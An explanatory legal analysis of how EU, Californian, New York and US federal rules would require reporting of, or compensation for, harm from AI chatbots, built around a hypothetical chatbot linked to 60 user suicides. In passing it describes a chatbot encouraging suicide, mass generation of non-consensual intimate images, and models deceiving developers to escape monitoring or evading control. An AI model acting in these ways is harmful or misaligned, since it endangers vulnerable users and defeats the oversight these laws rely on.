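The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or control safety equipment. Article 73 requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, to report every "serious incident" to the supervising authority in the country where it happened. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

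- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has up to 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone died. It has two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement".

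The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets these terms. One death is enough, and serious harm to health can include a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities. The Commission gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, so the cause can be a worsening error rate rather than a single bad answer, but under the health category it must still injure someone.

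The Commission's draft guidance would require reports of fundamental rights breaches only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a lending model that uses postcodes and so keeps rejecting people from mostly minority neighborhoods. Nobody could detect either bias from a single application. The AI Incident Database's editors would classify a purely statistical disparity as an "issue", but under the draft guidance it could be a serious incident.

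The reporting deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never tests for bias may have nothing to report. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes testing easier by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

A "widespread infringement" is unlawful conduct that harms "the collective interests of individuals" across several EU countries. The Commission lists public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among those interests. But it says a company has to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The category therefore doesn't add to what companies must report, though it does shorten the deadline. If a chatbot made millions of people in ten countries slightly lonelier, the company would have nothing to report unless the loneliness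 led to one of the four results that define a serious incident.

Under the draft guidance's test of causation, an incident caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or more probably than not would not have. In the example, a company that had only the statistics would put the chance that its chatbot contributed to any one death at 60 in 1,860, or about 3%. It could conclude that none of the deaths was reportable, which would apply the doubling rule from the Vioxx cases in a system meant to give early warning. The Act itself is stricter, because it requires providers to report a death as soon as they suspect a causal link, and a transcript in which the chatbot encouraged a suicide would be a good reason to suspect one.

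The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026, and the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes a delay to a chapter of the Act that doesn't contain Article 73. The later dates are probably right in practice, because the delayed chapter contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 has nothing to cover.

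### General-purpose models

A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, because its provider doesn't intend it for hiring, lending or another listed use. The company in the example would instead come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments didn't suspend it.

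OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a death, it has 10 days to report the death after learning that the model was involved. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for other serious harm. It can combine similar incidents in one report if they happen close together.

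The company in the example would therefore have to report each death it heard about and could reasonably link to its model. If families' lawyers contacted it about seven of the 60, the AI Office would get reports of seven. The code suggests looking for others in press reports, social media and incident databases, but most suicides never appear in them.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has clarified that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This might ease the fear of liability that McGregor blames for companies' silence, though a plaintiff who obtained the report could still learn a lot from it.

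Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on public health or society "that can be propagated at scale". This fits aggregate harm much better than the incident rules do. But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the code concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A slight rise in suicide among ordinary users isn't one of them, but companies that sign the code must also consider other risks to public health, so the AI Office would have grounds to ask about such a rise. The AI Office can now demand information, run its own evaluations and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments.

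From December 2, 2026, the EU's amended AI Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the ban, a regulator faced with Grok's 6,700 images an hour would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, but wouldn't have to grade each image or decide how many amount to a disaster.

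### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to making aggregate harm the unit of accountability. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including risks to elections, children, public health and people's "physical and mental well-being". They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

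The European Commission doesn't need an injured user to enforce the Digital Services Act. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act with features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, partly because the company hadn't properly assessed how those features affect users. In a Los Angeles lawsuit, by contrast, the plaintiff K.G.M. had to prove that similar features had harmed her in particular.

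These duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. The Commission then began considering whether to designate it. ChatGPT is hard to classify because the law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. It fits the definition of a search engine better when it looks things up on the web, but a conversation about suicide may not involve any search.

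A designation that covered only search could exclude most of the 60 conversations. If it covered all of ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to assess this kind of risk every year and send the assessment to the Commission, but it wouldn't have to report any particular death. The audit matters a great deal because the law doesn't define how much risk is too much and the company writes the first draft of its own assessment.

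### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold applies however few people use the model, and a smaller model can be exempt even if millions of teenagers talk to it every night.

SB 53's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

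- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, but also some events with a much lower threshold. A loss of control that injures one person is reportable. So is a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring, even if it injures nobody, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

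The 60 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law wouldn't cover them, for two reasons. First, the deaths must come from a single incident, and no single conversation caused more than one death, though a lawyer could argue that releasing the faulty version was the incident. Second, the model wasn't doing any of the three things the law lists. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it is generally a different crime from murder, and the list doesn't include it.

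New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and didn't require a single incident to cause them. The amended version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition, including the single-incident requirement, so it wouldn't cover the 60 deaths either.

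New York will require faster reports than California. A developer will have to notify a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a critical safety incident has occurred. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law gives injured people no right to sue, though they keep any claims they have under other laws.

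### Counting crisis referrals

Another California law, SB 243, deals directly with suicide. It covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI's characters clearly qualify. Whether ChatGPT does is arguable. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, but many people also use ChatGPT as a companion.

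California requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, the operator must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it made in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the figures.

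This report gives the total number of referrals, which doesn't measure harm. A chatbot makes a referral when its safeguards are working, at least partly. If it fails to recognize that someone is in danger and that person dies, the count doesn't change. The faulty version in the example might even lower the count by making fewer referrals.

The law also doesn't require the operator to say how many people it referred or how many users it has. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a single user could add more than 100 to the total. If the total doubled, that could reflect more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. The report would be more useful if it also gave the number of different people referred, the number of active users, and the share of suicidal conversations, estimated from a random sample, in which the chatbot should have made a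 referral but didn't.

Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator violated the law can sue for their damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The minimum award and the fees make small claims more practical, which helps with Smuha's threshold problem. A bereaved family would still have to show that the violation led to the death.

### Reporting flaws before anyone is hurt

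A federal bill, H.R. 9333, uses a different unit, the "flaw". Representative Deborah Ross introduced it in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows an AI system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it harms anyone. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop a national database for flaws and work out common definitions with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

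Under the bill, a tendency to respond badly to people in despair would count as a flaw from the day the company released the new version, before anyone died. The bill therefore fits the example better than the other American proposals, but reporting would be voluntary. It would also have NIST convene experts to consider whether tracking actual incidents would be useful and worth the cost. McGregor considers voluntary reporting a sensible start and expects a difficult political fight over terms and thresholds.

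A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would make reporting mandatory. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, designated developers would have seven days to report specific dangerous behaviors and security failures, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would replace the state reporting rules in SB 53 and RAISE with a federal rule. It would let the government suspend a dangerous model, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that this power depends on the same threshold of about 50 casualties in a single incident.

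The table shows what the company in the example would have to report about the 60 deaths.

| Law or bill | Duty to report | Recipient and timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None, unless the chatbot is a high-risk system | National authority, within 10 days of learning of a death, probably from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Each death it learns of and reasonably links to its model | AI Office, within 10 days under the code |
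| Digital Services Act | A risk assessment, if the Commission designates the service | Commission, every year |
| SB 53 | None | |
| RAISE Act | None | |
| SB 243 | The number of crisis referrals, if it is a companion chatbot | California's Office of Suicide Prevention, every year from July 2027 |
| H.R. 9333 | None, but it could report the flaw voluntarily | NIST's database, if the bill passes |

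### Why the thresholds are high

The American frontier laws are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. If a model helps someone release a virus, the government has to know within hours, while a slow harm leaves more time for study. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as using transparency first to build the evidence for later regulation.

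A high threshold is also clear. A company can usually tell whether an attack has injured more than 50 people, but it might need years to establish that its chatbot contributed to 60 of 1,860 suicides by users. It would be unfair to punish a company for failing to report something it couldn't have known. The European Commission adds that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. If the company had to report all 1,860 suicides, about 97% of its reports would concern deaths to which the chatbot hadn't contributed.

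These are good reasons to have a fast, simple rule for catastrophes, but not to make it the only rule. A state can require a phone call within 24 hours about an attack and a yearly statistical report about everything else, much as a hospital reports an outbreak immediately and its infection rates later.

The reports also contain very little. SB 53 requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't require the number of users or of similar events, so the state couldn't use the reports to calculate an incident rate. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, which won't help a victim identify the company responsible. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act because the office that would receive its incident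 reports would have no power to demand documents. Federal investigators, by contrast, can subpoena evidence after a plane crash.

EU law has a better rule for medical devices than for AI. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents or expected side effects above the rate it predicted, if the increase could change the balance between the device's risks and benefits. The AI Act has no equivalent of this trend report, although the Commission drew on its medical device guidance in deciding which injuries count as serious for AI.

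A similar rule for chatbots could count dangerous replies instead of deaths. Suppose the company in the example had said in advance that it expected 2% of its replies to suicidal users to be dangerous, and the new version raised the rate to 2.5%. It could detect the change by grading about 14,000 replies from each version, each to a different user. If 0.15% of users show suicidal signs each week, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, that would be 30,000 out of 20 million users. The company could therefore have found and reported the problem within a week or two of the release, when the expected number of additional deaths was only one or two.

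Such a rule would have to stop companies from predicting a high rate so that they never exceed it. A regulator could require them to use the previous version's measured rate instead.

### Compensation in Europe

These reports don't compensate bereaved families, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive may help, because it makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. Software is clearly a product under the directive, while American judges are still deciding whether ChatGPT is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and EU countries must write it into their own law.

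The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves, so rejected job applicants and customers misled by a brokerage's chatbot would have to rely on other laws. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

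A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes both easier to prove. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as chat logs and test results. The court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage.

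If the product was defective and the damage is "typically consistent with the defect", the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In the example, suicide is the kind of harm to expect from a chatbot that handles despair badly. If all 1,860 families sued and the presumption held in every case, the company would pay for 31 times as many deaths as it had contributed to. If the company could rebut the presumption by showing that 97% of the deaths would have happened anyway, all the families would lose, including the 60 with a valid claim. Courts will probably have to rely on transcripts to tell which claims are valid, as the American suits do. The disclosure rule should at least help European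 families who can't get into a relative's account.

Products already on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules. That matters less for a chatbot than for a washing machine, because companies replace AI models so often. A new model released in 2027 should come under the new rules.

The EU also allows representative actions, in which an approved consumer organization or public body sues on behalf of consumers over breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the product liability rules. To get an order stopping an unlawful practice, the organization doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. Representative actions therefore suit aggregate harm well, provided the practice breaks one of these laws.

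Compensation is harder to win because it still depends on consumers' individual losses. Each EU country decides whether its residents must opt in to a case or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. If a chatbot's unlawful practice cost 10 million people €5 each, an opt-out case could recover €50 million, but an opt-in case that attracted 1% of them could recover only €500,000, which might not cover the fees for lawyers and experts.
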